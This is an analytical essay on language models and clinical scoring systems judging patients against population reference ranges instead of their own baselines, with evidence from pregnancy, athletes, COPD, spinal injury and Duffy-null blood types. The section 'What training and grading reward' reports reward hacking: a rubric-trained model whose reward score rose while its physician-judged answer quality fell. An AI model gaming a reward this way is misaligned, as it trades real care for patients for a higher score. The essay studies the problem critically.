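PRISM's interval for creatinine is 0.6–1.2, so B's usual 1.4 would appear among the critical findings as "elevated". The usual oxygen saturation of the patient with the heart defect would also appear there, as "low", because the limit is 95%. A's 1.1 would almost certainly go under "within normal limits", and in the sample prompts that list gives only the names of the tests, so A's rise would not appear in the text. PRISM also passes the numbers to the model through an encoder that turns measurements into inputs the model can use, so the value isn't lost. But the history from before the patient's arrival covers only 96 hours and consists of vital signs and heart tracings.

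The mean and standard deviation used for the labels come from 116,186 emergency visits, so the "population" includes many sick people. The 30% rule is also a poor measure of danger. It labels a life-threatening blood pH of 7.0 only "low" because that is just 5% below the limit, while it labels an eosinophil count of 0%, which is often harmless, "critically low".

None of this shows that the labels distort PRISM's predictions. Removing the 96-hour history lowered its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't, by about two percentage points, so recent personal data evidently helped despite the labels. But in their main comparisons, Shafiq and colleagues removed whole streams of data without changing the labelling rule. Measuring the rule's effect would require giving the model the same numbers with and without the labels.

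A prompt can also make a model compare patients with the population average. Shen and colleagues prompt the model in their intensive-care system to imagine how an average patient with the same illness and treatment would progress, and to propose a new hypothesis only where the actual patient differs. They aim to personalise care, but the model could miss a patient whose course is average for the illness but a sharp change for that person.

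### Does learned knowledge outweigh the record?

Perhaps a model has the patient's baseline in its context but still answers from the reference interval it learned in training. If models generally favored what they learned in training over the context, they should resist medical evidence that contradicts what they learned.

Models mostly don't fall back on the group average. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) used 203 questions about whether one treatment works better than another, each paired with the clinical trials that answer it. Replacing the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance produced 809 items. Some of the altered trials described injecting patients with a bowling ball. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, overwhelmingly answered as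 though the trials were genuine.

Without the trials, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the substituted treatments, so they had some relevant knowledge, but the trials overrode it. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, each model answered "uncertain" on average less than 13 percentage points more often for the substituted treatments than for the real ones. Mo and colleagues also examined one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it processed trials of a "toaster". After about six mentions, the model's internal representation of the word resembled that of a treatment. Outside medicine, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single supplied source in 94–100% of cases, however certain their learned knowledge was.

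Other results are mixed. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) asked yes-or-no health questions with and without documents. GPT-4o was right 77.5% of the time with no document, 97.5% with a correct one and 64.5% with an incorrect one, so the documents influenced its answers a lot, but it was often right despite an incorrect one. Given both, it scored 94.5% when the correct document came first and 81.1% when the incorrect one did. Where a baseline appears in the record might likewise affect how a model uses it.

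The best evidence for the opposite view comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*. They built 5,383 pairs of cases, in which the second case keeps most of the first but replaces the details that decide the diagnosis. The models often stuck with the typical reading of a case after the decisive evidence had changed. Among pairs where a model got the first case right, GPT-5 gave the same diagnosis for the second 51.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43.0%. Some failures may be close calls, since Chen and colleagues started from cases where two diseases were almost equally likely, and GPT-5 diagnosed only 54.3% of the original cases correctly, though physicians accepted 96.1% of the 1,500 pairs they checked.

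The two sets of results are compatible if the models' behavior depends on the task. The models that read about bowling balls only had to report what the trials found, while those in *MedEinst* had to notice a few changed details and know what they implied. *Task Matters* (2025) similarly reports that conflict between context and learned knowledge has little effect on performance when a task needs little knowledge, but substantially impairs it when the task needs a lot.

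Judging A's creatinine is one of the harder tasks. The model has to find the 0.7 in the record and recognise that the rise to 1.1 matters. The record doesn't contradict what the model learned, because 1.1 is inside the reference interval. The model has to decide whether comparing 1.1 with that interval or with A's own 0.7 answers the question. GPT-5.4's low score on the less predictable links in the wearable data, described earlier, may reflect a failure of this kind, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had hardly any such difficulty, so a general preference for learned knowledge is a poor explanation. More plausibly, some models overlook a personal detail when nothing in the prompt indicates that it matters, but nobody has tested this with baselines.

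### What training and grading reward

When developers reward a model for good answers to open-ended health questions, they often score the answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model checks one by one. If rubrics give credit for citing guideline thresholds and advising a visit to the doctor, but not for using the person's own baseline, training could push a model towards population norms.

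The 29 general criteria in *Health-SCORE*, which Yang and colleagues distilled from HealthBench's physician-written ones and used as a training reward, partly fit this description. They reward following the latest clinical guidelines, conveying urgency and suggesting a healthcare provider. None mentions the person's usual values. One says only that the answer "should provide a combination therapy", which presumably made sense for the patients it came from. (The system selects the criteria relevant to each question, so it wouldn't apply this one everywhere.)

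But other criteria on the list work against the bias by rewarding replies that ask for missing information, avoid firm conclusions without it, and consider "patient factors" when recommending tests. A reply that asked B for earlier creatinine results should score well.

The way a reward combines its criteria may matter as much as the criteria themselves. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the usual reward, a weighted sum of medical criteria. The model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physician-written criteria for an appropriate answer fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases to see which changes affected the reward. Naming an extra medical item raised it by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3 and deleting the key advice lowered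 it by 0.9, and neither effect was larger than that of a harmless paraphrase.

Under such a reward, the model would lose almost no points for a false alarm that sends B for more tests, and few for leaving out the one sentence A needs, that the creatinine has risen by more than half. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a related imbalance in HealthBench, where 76.1% of criteria reward the presence of some content and 22.5% reward its absence. Rubric design can avoid this problem. When *Scoring Higher* grouped criteria that had to be met together, and added conditions that voided a whole group, a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points.

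Graders can introduce the bias themselves. *Task Matters* warns that learned knowledge may bias a language model acting as a judge, so a judge that relied on the reference interval could mark down a correct interpretation specific to the patient. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, an answer could reach the right conclusion for the case and still lose points for not citing its evidence explicitly. But that benchmark also penalises misused thresholds, and *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) judges each answer against criteria written for that patient. In the latter evaluation, good treatment decisions didn't reliably come with enough attention to the patient's own evidence.

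The idea that rewards cause population-norm bias is a conjecture. No rubric here explicitly rewards using a population norm over a patient's known baseline, and none of these studies measured whether training increased that error.

### Telling the causes apart

If a model raises a false alarm about B's creatinine of 1.4, changing one thing at a time would help narrow down the reason.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
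|---|---|---|
| No personal data | Add several earlier results of 1.4 | The false alarm disappears |
| Missing information treated as normal | State that B's usual level is unknown, instead of leaving it out | The reply asks for earlier results |
| Labels | Remove the "H" and any "critical" heading, but keep the numbers | False alarms become rarer |
| Learned knowledge | Use an invented blood test, with its range and B's history only in the prompt | False alarms are rarer than for creatinine |
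| Training text | Compare tests for which the corpus often or seldom discusses personal change | False alarms are more common where it seldom does |
| Rewards | Test one model before and after reward training | False alarms increase |

Every comparison after the first two should include B's earlier results, because without them the reference interval may be the best standard available. Several causes could also act together. The invented test uses the made-up words of Mo and colleagues, and it removes only the memorised range. If false alarms are just as common with an invented test and no labels, the likelier explanation is a general habit of comparing results with ranges. A model could have learned that habit from training text or from rewards. Testing a model before and after reward training would separate these two sources. This requires an open model such as Qwen3-4B, because outsiders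 generally can't test ChatGPT or Claude as they were before reward training.

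## Who is misjudged, and what can it cost them?

Whatever causes population-norm bias, it does little harm to someone whose usual values are near the average, because comparing them with the population or with themselves gives much the same answer. The people at risk are those whose usual values lie well away from it. They include many endurance athletes, people with chronic lung disease, people with a high spinal cord injury and frail older people. (Pregnancy, hormone therapy and the Duffy-null blood type, which lowers white-cell counts harmlessly, also shift what is usual.)

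British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) chart to spot patients who are getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives each vital sign 0 points inside a normal band and up to 3 points outside it, and staff add up the points. The College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent response to a total of 5 and an urgent ward review for a 3 on any single measure.

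The chart is a convenient set of population thresholds because it covers all four groups. These are its scores for one invented person from each, on a usual day and after a change that someone should look into:

| Person and measurement | Usual value | Points | Changed value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance athlete, resting pulse | 40 | 3 | 85 | 0 |
| Person with chronic lung disease, oxygen saturation while on oxygen | 90% | 5 | 97% | 2 |
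| Person with a high spinal cord injury, systolic pressure while seated | 100 | 2 | 125 | 0 |
| Frail nursing-home resident, temperature | 36.0 °C | 1 | 37.3 °C | 0 |

(The saturation scores include 2 points for being on oxygen.) In every row, the score falls just as the reason for concern appears.

The table makes NEWS2 look slightly worse than it is. A seriously ill patient usually scores on several measures at once, and the chart has a second oxygen scale for some people with lung disease. Nobody has shown that a language model would repeat NEWS2's errors. Its training text almost certainly contains both the NEWS2 bands and the specialist guidance that corrects them.

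### Endurance athletes

Doctors call a resting heart rate below 60 beats a minute bradycardia. According to *Abnormal electrocardiogram findings in athletes*, a European consensus statement, up to 80% of high-level athletes have it. *Wide Spectrum of Bradyarrhythmias and Supraventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Sportsmen*, a review, describes rates of 51 to 60 as common in athletes and rates below 50 as rare outside highly trained endurance athletes. Waking rates below 35 are rare even among elite athletes.

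If a model mistakes a healthy rower's pulse of 40 for a problem, the likely result is an ECG, a referral and some worry. A few questions would usually prevent this. *Athlete's ECG Made Easy* treats a heart rate between 30 and 60 as benign unless the athlete has symptoms or another rhythm disturbance. It advises further evaluation if the rate is 30 or below, or if the heart pauses for three seconds or more. A harmless slow rate should disappear when the athlete starts to exercise.

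When a rower's resting pulse rises to 85, more than double its usual rate, the change is likely to be missed. The cause could be an infection, dehydration or an abnormal heart rhythm, but it could also be coffee. No one knows how often a serious cause is overlooked this way.

A long record of slow readings doesn't guarantee health either. The European statement cites a study of 157 former elite athletes who had resting heart rates below 50 when they competed. More than five years after they stopped training and competing, 65% still had bradycardia and 18% had a rate below 50. *Intrinsic Versus Extrinsic Sinus and Atrioventricular Nodes Dysfunction in Athletes* describes a concern that decades of heavy training may wear out the heart's own pacemaker early, though the clinical data are scarce. So "that's normal for you" would be a poor reply to a retired rower with a pulse of 42 who has started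 to feel faint.

### People with chronic lung disease

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) narrows the airways, and some people with it have trouble clearing carbon dioxide. Too much oxygen can raise their carbon dioxide to a dangerous level, a condition called hypercapnia. *Oxygen saturation targets for adults with acute hypoxemia* compares guidelines. The British Thoracic Society recommends a saturation of 94–98% for most acutely ill patients but 88–92% for those at risk of hypercapnia. Other bodies set lower general targets, and nearly all use 88–92% for the at-risk group.

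This range is a treatment target for a group, not a personal baseline. Many people with COPD normally have a saturation above 92%. If someone's saturation is usually 95% at home and falls to 90%, the reading is within the target range even though the person has got worse.

A patient whose correct target saturation is 88–92% can be subject to a false alarm and then a missed change. On the ordinary NEWS2 scale, a saturation of 90% scores 3 points, so someone may turn up the oxygen. When the saturation then rises to 97%, it scores 0, and the treatment seems to have worked while carbon dioxide builds up in the blood.

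*Effect of high flow oxygen on mortality in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* (2010) reports a randomised trial that measured the harm of giving too much oxygen. Ambulance crews in Hobart, Tasmania, treated 405 patients for a suspected flare-up of COPD. Some crews gave high-flow oxygen, the standard treatment at the time, while others adjusted the flow to the patient. In the high-flow group, 21 of 226 patients died (9%), compared with 7 of 179 (4%) in the adjusted group. If the estimate is right, high-flow oxygen caused about one extra death for every 19 patients who received it.

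There were only 28 deaths, so the estimate is imprecise, and adjusted treatment may have cut the risk of death by anywhere from 11% to 80%. The trial also compared a fixed high flow with an adjusted one, so it doesn't show what happens when a doctor or a model aims for a normal 96%. The result may not carry over to intensive care, where *Effects of a lower versus a higher oxygenation target* found no fewer deaths with a lower target among patients with COPD. That paper traces the 88–92% convention mainly to the Hobart trial. Still, the trial is the best evidence for any of the four groups that applying the wrong standard can cause deaths.

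NEWS2's second oxygen scale reverses the scores in the table, giving a patient on oxygen 2 points at 90% saturation and 5 at 97%. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* restricts the scale to patients with confirmed hypercapnic respiratory failure and a prescribed target of 88–92%.

Changing the standard carries its own risk, because a low saturation can be usual for someone and still be a sign that their lungs are failing. *NEWS 2 – too little evidence to implement?* tried to estimate this risk from an earlier group of patients with COPD flare-ups. Of 62 patients who had scored 7 or more on the original chart and later died, 27 would have dropped to a lower alert level on the new scale. The calculation appears to include patients whom the college's guidance would leave on the ordinary scale, and it can't show that a higher alert level would have saved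 anyone.

### People with a high spinal cord injury

The brain keeps blood pressure up partly by sending signals down the spinal cord that tighten the blood vessels. An injury high in the cord interrupts those signals. Paralyzed Veterans of America's clinical guideline, *Evaluation and Management of Autonomic Dysreflexia and Other Autonomic Dysfunctions* (2020), gives an average systolic pressure of about 110 lying down and 100 seated for adults with injuries at or above T6, the sixth thoracic vertebra, in the upper back. But among US veterans, records showed low pressure in only 39% of those with neck injuries and 23.5% of those with injuries between T1 and T6.

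The same injury can also cause autonomic dysreflexia, a sudden rise in blood pressure. A full bladder, a pressure sore or even a tight shoelace can set off a reflex that narrows the blood vessels below the injury, and the brain can't send the signals that would relax them. Without treatment, this can lead to a brain haemorrhage, seizures or death. Paralyzed Veterans of America defines dysreflexia in adults as a systolic pressure more than 20 mmHg above the person's usual level. Someone whose seated systolic pressure is usually 100 meets that definition at 125, which would be unremarkable in most people. SCIRE Project, a review of evidence on spinal cord injury, also warns that a rise into the normal range could be dysreflexia.

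Not every such rise is an emergency. The first steps are to sit the person up and look for the trigger. The guideline's panel suggests considering drugs once the pressure reaches 150, but acknowledges that no study shows exactly what level is dangerous.

The baseline also has to be reliable. *Prevalence of Autonomic Dysreflexia in Patients with Spinal Cord Injury above T6* argues that single readings can't capture such unstable pressure. Posture alone could account for half of the 20 mmHg if someone compared a reading taken lying down with a baseline taken in a wheelchair.

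A false alarm is also possible. A doctor who doesn't know the patient might respond to a seated pressure of 100 by giving fluids or looking for bleeding, and a model might suggest an urgent hospital visit. But a low resting pressure may not be entirely harmless, since emerging evidence indicates that it affects cognition and circulation in the brain.

*Acute Pulmonary Oedema and Hypercapnic Respiratory Failure* (Ghannoum, Young and Rao, 2026) describes how hospital staff missed a probable case of dysreflexia. A 67-year-old man with a neck injury and known dysreflexia was in hospital with pneumonia. One night he suddenly struggled to breathe and lost consciousness, and his systolic pressure rose to 167 from its usual 125–130. Staff did not suspect dysreflexia during the emergency, so they did not systematically record whether his bowels, clothing or position might have triggered it.

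A systolic pressure of 167 scores 0 on NEWS2, as does anything from 111 to 219. The patient's saturation of 77% and loss of consciousness would still have triggered an alert, but the score would not have pointed to dysreflexia. He recovered and went home on day 35. Pneumonia, three litres of fluid and a stiff heart probably contributed to the crisis, and we can't tell from this case whether suspecting dysreflexia earlier would have prevented it.

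Population norms don't explain every missed case. Alwashmi's *Spinal Cord Injury and Autonomic Dysreflexia* (2022) describes a 48-year-old man who had made numerous visits to clinics and hospitals with sweating, headaches and high blood pressure. Doctors repeatedly gave him antibiotics for urinary infections, and blood-pressure drugs that made him dizzy and constipated. When he finally got the right diagnosis, his pressure was 187/110, which is high for anybody. Staff sat him up, took off his tight socks and emptied his bladder, and his pressure fell to 149/88 within minutes. The earlier doctors knew his pressure was high but apparently didn't think of dysreflexia.

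### Frail older people

Frail older people often have a low body temperature and a weak fever response, so US guidance on infection in nursing homes counts a rise of more than 1.1 °C above a resident's baseline as a fever. It also counts a single oral reading above 37.8 °C or repeated readings above 37.2 °C. Under the baseline rule, a resident who is usually at 36.0 °C has a fever above 37.1 °C, a full degree below the lowest temperature that gets points for fever in NEWS2.

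The change most likely to be missed is an infection, because the person's temperature looks normal, and missing it delays treatment. This conclusion is reasoned from a definition, so it doesn't show how many infections a baseline rule would catch earlier, or how many residents would be tested needlessly. A person's temperature varies by about half a degree over the day, and ear, mouth and armpit thermometers give different readings, so comparing readings taken at different times or with different types of thermometer could by itself produce much of a 1.1 °C rise.

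A false alarm is less harmful. A resident whose temperature is 35.9 °C every morning scores 1 point each time. But serious infection can also lower a frail person's temperature, so staff should disregard a low reading only if they have a record showing that it's usual for that resident. A relative who asks a chatbot about a temperature of 37.3 °C may not have such a record, and a resident with dementia may be unable to describe other symptoms.

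### How the harms differ

As with creatinine, the same people get false alarms repeatedly. The athlete and the seated patient in the table would set off their alarms nearly every time. False alarms lead to more tests and worry, and they can also lead to missed changes, because people learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

A false alarm does the most harm when it leads to treatment. An unnecessary ECG takes up an afternoon, but unnecessary oxygen can kill. The harm from a missed change depends on how quickly the condition gets worse. Dysreflexia can become dangerous within minutes, an infection within hours and an acute kidney injury within days. A reassuring answer from a model does the most harm when the person would otherwise have called for help.

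| Harm | Evidence from ordinary care | Evidence from language-model use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong treatment | Strong for excess oxygen; one case report of repeated antibiotics and blood-pressure drugs for missed dysreflexia | None known |
| Delay | Case reports of missed dysreflexia, with other possible causes of harm | None known |
| False reassurance | A guideline's warning that clinicians may overlook a rise from a low baseline | Predicted |
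| Needless tests | Expected, because population thresholds flag harmless values | Predicted |
| Worry | Expected for the same reason | Predicted; Geoffrey Fowler's "F" for heart health is a related anecdote |

No published report appears to describe a patient harmed because a language model used a population norm in place of a known baseline, but this is only weak reassurance. If a chatbot told someone with a spinal injury that a systolic blood pressure of 125 was healthy and the person then had a stroke, the hospital would record the stroke but might never learn about the chatbot.

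### When people dispute the norm itself

Researchers can test an oxygen target by counting deaths, as they did in Hobart, but they have no comparable test for how much eye contact a child should make. Whether an autistic child who looks away is doing badly depends on what the child is trying to do, who else is in the room and what counts as a good outcome. So a model can misjudge behaviour even when it correctly measures how far that behaviour is from the average.

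*Neurodiversity-Aware Multimodal Affective Computing for Neurodevelopmental Assessment* (Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga, 2026) discusses this problem in software that assesses people from video, speech and other signals. It uses the term "normative bias" for treating a difference from the population as sufficient evidence that someone is functioning badly. This overlaps with population-norm bias but isn't the same. A system can show normative bias towards a person with no known baseline. It can also compare people with the population without showing normative bias, as long as it doesn't equate difference with harm.

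Some autistic people rock or flap their hands to calm themselves. A system that counts these movements as symptoms raises a false alarm. Others learn to hide their autistic traits, which brings their behaviour closer to the population's norm but may not make them feel better. If a teenager began hiding such movements at school, comparing them with the population would make this look like an improvement. Comparing the teenager's behaviour with their own past would show a change, but someone would still have to ask whether it was welcome.

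Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga propose that software record how a person compares with the population separately from how they compare with their own baseline. In their invented example, two people both score 0.50 on a behavioural measure. The population's mean is 0.40 and its standard deviation is 0.10, so both people are one standard deviation above average. But one person usually scores 0.44 and the other 0.52, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the first is three standard deviations above their own baseline and the second is one below theirs.

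Behaviour also depends on setting more than creatinine does. A child may talk freely at home and hardly at all in a clinic, so the proposed software would compare each observation with earlier ones from similar settings when there are enough. Few children will have that kind of record. When a person has little history, the software would rely more on the population average and indicate that the personal baseline is weak.

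Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga call all this a "design recommendation". They trained no system and studied no participants, and they don't claim that personal baselines have improved neurodevelopmental assessment. They also stress that a baseline describes how someone has behaved, not how that person should or would prefer to behave.

A personal baseline could even be the wrong standard for deciding whether someone needs support. A person who has always needed help to communicate hasn't changed, but still needs help.

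### Do language models define disability too narrowly?

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on judging the need for care. In Poland, local boards decide whether a disabled person requires constant or long-term care because they can't meet their "basic life needs" without help. An assessment sometimes takes less than ten minutes. The decision affects benefits that a family may depend on, for example when a parent has to give up paid work to provide care.

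Wodziński and colleagues gave fictional cases of autism, ADHD, dyslexia and similar conditions to 18 physicians and 17 psychologists. Each expert assessed ten cases, rating the person's functioning from 1 to 5 and deciding whether the person needed care. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, assessed two versions of every case three times. The versions differed either in the order of the information or in the facial expression in an attached photograph, neither of which should matter.

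These changes had no significant effect on the experts or the models. The groups did differ in how often they decided that someone needed care:

| Group | Average number of "yes" decisions per ten cases |
|---|---|
| Psychologists | 5.35 |
| Physicians | 3.67 |
| Language models | 3.57 |

Physicians and psychologists rated the people's functioning similarly, so the gap between them seems to come from what they counted as a need. In interviews, most psychologists included emotional, social and communication needs, while most physicians concentrated on bodily functions and self-care, such as eating, dressing and walking. Most models gave definitions like the physicians'. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication, but this didn't make it answer "yes" more often.

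The "reductionist bias" in the title is this narrow reading of need, which has little to do with comparing people with a norm. The experiment never varied what was usual for a person, so it can't show whether a model would have ignored that information. The only obvious comparison with other people was the functioning scale, whose middle option was "average", and the models' ratings on it were similar to the experts'. A model could take full account of each person's baseline and still refuse support because it doesn't count communication as a basic need.

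The study is also small, comparing 35 volunteers with seven models. Its statistics treat repeated runs of the same model as separate raters, which makes the models' difference from psychologists look more certain than it is. Functioning ratings were not significantly related to decisions about care in either group. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate relationship, though Wodziński and colleagues interpret the result as inconsistency. The models received no instructions about which view of disability to take, and such instructions might have changed their answers. No real applicant lost support, so any harm to families remains a prediction.

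### Don't doctors make the same mistakes?

Human clinicians make these mistakes too. Paralyzed Veterans of America warn that clinicians may overlook dysreflexia because the patient's baseline blood pressure is low, and that few clinicians outside spinal-injury care have seen a case. In *Improving Safe Oxygen Therapy Through Education*, an emergency department project, nurses knew that oxygen needs monitoring but were less sure of the right targets, particularly for patients at risk of hypercapnia. The high-flow oxygen in Hobart was standard human practice. The models in the Polish study were about as restrictive as the physicians.

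No study appears to have tested doctors and language models on the same measurements with different patient baselines, so there are no grounds for calling the models worse. They may well be better at avoiding some of these errors. A model with broad medical knowledge is more likely than a busy emergency doctor to connect a spinal injury, sweating and a headache with dysreflexia. That connection might have spared Alwashmi's patient several rounds of antibiotics. But medical knowledge doesn't include a patient's usual blood pressure, which the model has to get from a record or by asking.

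A doctor at the bedside can see the wheelchair, take the blood pressure again and ask a carer what is usual for the patient. Some patients also carry this information. Hagen (2026), in *Development of autonomic dysreflexia card*, describes an international emergency card with personal details and instructions for managing an episode. Someone at home who types only "125 over 80, bad headache" gives a chatbot none of this information.

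If many doctors relied on the same model, their errors would also become less independent. Suppose two doctors each miss a certain kind of dysreflexia 30% of the time. If they judge independently, they would both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they both accept the answer of a single model that also misses it 30% of the time, they would both miss it 30% of the time, and the second opinion would add nothing. Real doctors share textbooks and training, so even without the model their rate of shared misses would fall between 9% and 30%.

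Answers also vary between models and between conversations, but asking again may not help if every answer comes from the same mistaken assumption. In the Polish study, the number of "yes" decisions varied more among the models' runs than among physicians, yet most of the seven models, from five companies, shared the narrow definition of need. The results suggest that current models might reinforce the physicians' view rather than give disability boards the independent second opinion that Wodziński and colleagues had raised as a possibility.

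One advantage of a shared error is that a developer can correct it for every user at once, whereas hospitals have to train their nurses one department at a time. But the developer has to notice it first. If 1% of users have unusual baselines, and the model is right about only 50% of them but 95% of everyone else, the error lowers overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

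## Would comparing people with a narrower group solve the problem?

The usual remedy for a misleading reference interval is a separate interval for a subgroup, such as women, children or people in the second trimester of pregnancy. Laboratories already print many of these intervals, and a developer could give them to a language model or state the patient's group in the prompt. Subgroup intervals work best when being in the group directly changes the measurement and the patient's group is known.

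### Pregnancy

During pregnancy the kidneys filter about 50% more than usual, so creatinine falls. Skinner, Birnie and colleagues (2024), in *Defining normal serum creatinine in pregnancy*, followed 476 people at a hospital in Bristol. They left out those with complications such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, and calculated upper limits of 0.75, 0.71 and 0.75 mg/dL for the three trimesters. The systematic review *Serum creatinine in pregnancy* uses an interval of 0.51 to 1.02 mg/dL for women who aren't pregnant. A result of 0.9 mg/dL at 28 weeks is therefore within the general interval but well above the limit for pregnancy.

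The review proposed investigating pregnant patients above 0.87, but Skinner and colleagues argue that this threshold is too high. In their study, it flagged five people, two of whom had pre-eclampsia. The new limits flagged 33, including four of the 12 people with pre-eclampsia. But about 2.5% of healthy people exceed an upper limit in each round of testing, so three rounds could flag up to 7% of healthy people by chance, and the 33 people flagged were only 8% of those in the study. The study doesn't show that investigating the extra 28 would help them.

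General intervals also mislead on other tests. TSH, the hormone that controls the thyroid, tends to fall in early pregnancy. *Reference Intervals of Thyroid Hormones and Correlation of BMI with Thyroid Function* reports that the general limits would misclassify 19.7% of pregnant women from China's Zhuang ethnic group. Most of these errors were false alarms about low TSH, but 2.5% of the women had a high TSH that the general limits would miss. Bohn's *Closing the evidence gaps in trimester-specific pregnancy reference intervals for biochemical markers* presents a Canadian study of about 135 healthy pregnant people, in which 17 of 24 blood markers changed during pregnancy or soon after. *Potential pregnancy reference intervals determined*, a summary from the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine, reports that the general interval flagged creatinine in 33% of participants in the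 first trimester and 63% in the third, presumably for being too low.

Laboratories often don't know whether a patient is pregnant or how many weeks along she is. In the Clinical Chemistry podcast *Unmet clinical needs and remaining challenges of pregnancy reference intervals*, two Vancouver specialists explain that good reference intervals for pregnancy are also hard to produce. Normal values can change from week to week, each stage needs its own sample of 120 healthy people, and up to half of volunteers drop out or become ineligible. The group also has no sharp boundary after birth. *Pregnancy and postpartum dynamics revealed by millions of lab tests* (2024) examined 76 tests across more than 300,000 pregnancies and found that about half of the tests took between three months and a year to return to baseline.

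A reference interval for pregnancy can still miss a change in one person. If someone's creatinine rises from 0.40 to 0.68 in the second trimester, it has gone up by 70% but is still below the upper limit of 0.71. Skinner and colleagues found that creatinine normally rose by only about 7% between 36 weeks and birth. In ten participants it rose to more than 1.5 times its earlier level, and three of those ten had pregnancy-induced high blood pressure, compared with about 5% of all participants.

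### The Duffy-null blood type

Neutrophils are white blood cells that fight infection, and a low count can be a sign of bone marrow disease or a drug's side effect. In people with the Duffy-null blood type, a one-letter change in DNA stops red blood cells from making a protein called the Duffy antigen. These people have fewer neutrophils in their blood but a normal number in the body overall. Research in mice suggests that more of the cells settle in the spleen. Between 80% and 100% of people in West Africa are Duffy-null, compared with more than half of people in parts of the Middle East and under 1% of people with European or East Asian ancestry.

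*Multinational assessment of absolute neutrophil counts and white blood cell counts* (Hibbs, Chipare et al., 2025) reports counts in healthy Duffy-null adults in four countries. *Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts* (Barouqa, Ashfaq et al., 2026) does the same using hospital records from Alabama.

| Healthy Duffy-null adults | Central 95% of counts (per microlitre) | Laboratory's lower limit | Below that limit |
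|---|---|---|---|
| Namibia | 820–6,370 | 2,000 | 27.9% |
| Jazan, Saudi Arabia | 1,140–5,290 | 2,500 | 50.9% |
| United Kingdom | 1,185–5,462 | 2,000 | 26.0% |
| Boston, United States | 1,210–5,390 | 1,920 | 21.7% |
| Mobile, Alabama | 1,010–4,340 | 1,800 | At least 75% |

(The last percentage follows from the Alabama group's upper quartile, which was 1,760.)

In Jazan, the laboratory's interval doesn't even suit the local majority. *The Duffy-null phenotype in Saudi Arabia* (Madkhali, 2026) reports that 78.3% of Saudi blood donors there are Duffy-null. If the interval's limit flags half of the Duffy-null donors, it flags about 40% of all healthy Saudi donors there.

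According to Hibbs and colleagues, these false alarms have led to unnecessary bone marrow biopsies, reduced doses of chemotherapy and of the antipsychotic clozapine, and exclusion from clinical trials. *Frequency of benign neutropenia among Black versus White individuals* found that doctors at one American medical centre performed biopsies for mildly low counts more often on Black patients than on White ones. A biopsy there is painful and costs about $6,000. *Incidence of Typical Neutrophil Count With Fy(a-b-) Status Among Hematology Referrals* attributed the low count to Duffy-null status in 50 of 78 patients referred to a specialist for low neutrophils.

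An interval that includes lower counts is safe only if those counts are harmless, and there is good evidence that they are in Duffy-null people. *Characterization of the phenotypic consequences of the Duffy-null genotype* searched three large American databases for links between the genotype and more than 1,400 conditions. Only the link with the white cell count itself held up across the databases.

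It's less clear where the new limit should be. Hibbs and colleagues pooled their four groups and got an interval of about 1,200 to 5,400. A project at 23 American sites, which its leaders discuss on the podcast HemeTalks, puts the lower limit near 1,000. A healthy person's count of 1,100 would therefore be low by the first interval but normal by the second. The Alabama group's median was only 1,450, compared with about 2,500 to 2,800 in the four countries, but the group consisted of hospital patients who'd had a reason to have their blood type checked, and that selection may have lowered the figures.

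Most people don't know their Duffy status, as Lauren Merz, a haematologist who worked on the four-country study, points out in Healio's *More work to do to determine cost-effectiveness of universal Duffy testing* (2025). Her team modelled adding a Duffy test to the routine blood screening of American infants, which the American Society of Hematology's press release *Universal Duffy Testing is Likely Cost Effective for U.S. Population* (2024) describes as potentially cost-effective. Barouqa and colleagues suggest a cheaper start, which is printing both intervals for people with confirmed Duffy-null status and considering a test for anyone who is well but has a persistently low neutrophil count.

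### Race in kidney equations

Until 2021, most American laboratories converted creatinine into an estimated filtration rate differently for Black patients. The CKD-EPI equation of 2009 combined creatinine, age and sex, then raised the result by 15.9% if the patient was Black. The equation made this adjustment because Black participants in the data used to develop it had higher creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same measured filtration rate. People often attributed the difference to muscle mass, though the evidence for that was poor.

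For a 50-year-old man with person B's creatinine of 1.4, the 2009 equation gives a filtration rate of 58 if he isn't Black and 67 if he is. A rate that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so his recorded race alone could determine whether he gets a diagnosis.

Critics argued that race is a social category, with no rule for classifying someone with one Black parent, for example. They also argued that the higher estimate delayed care. American patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated rate falls to 20, and a Black patient's adjusted estimate reached 20 only when the unadjusted one had fallen to about 17. Defenders replied that the adjustment made estimates more accurate for Black patients on average, and that without it doctors might withhold useful drugs, give too little chemotherapy or turn away healthy kidney donors.

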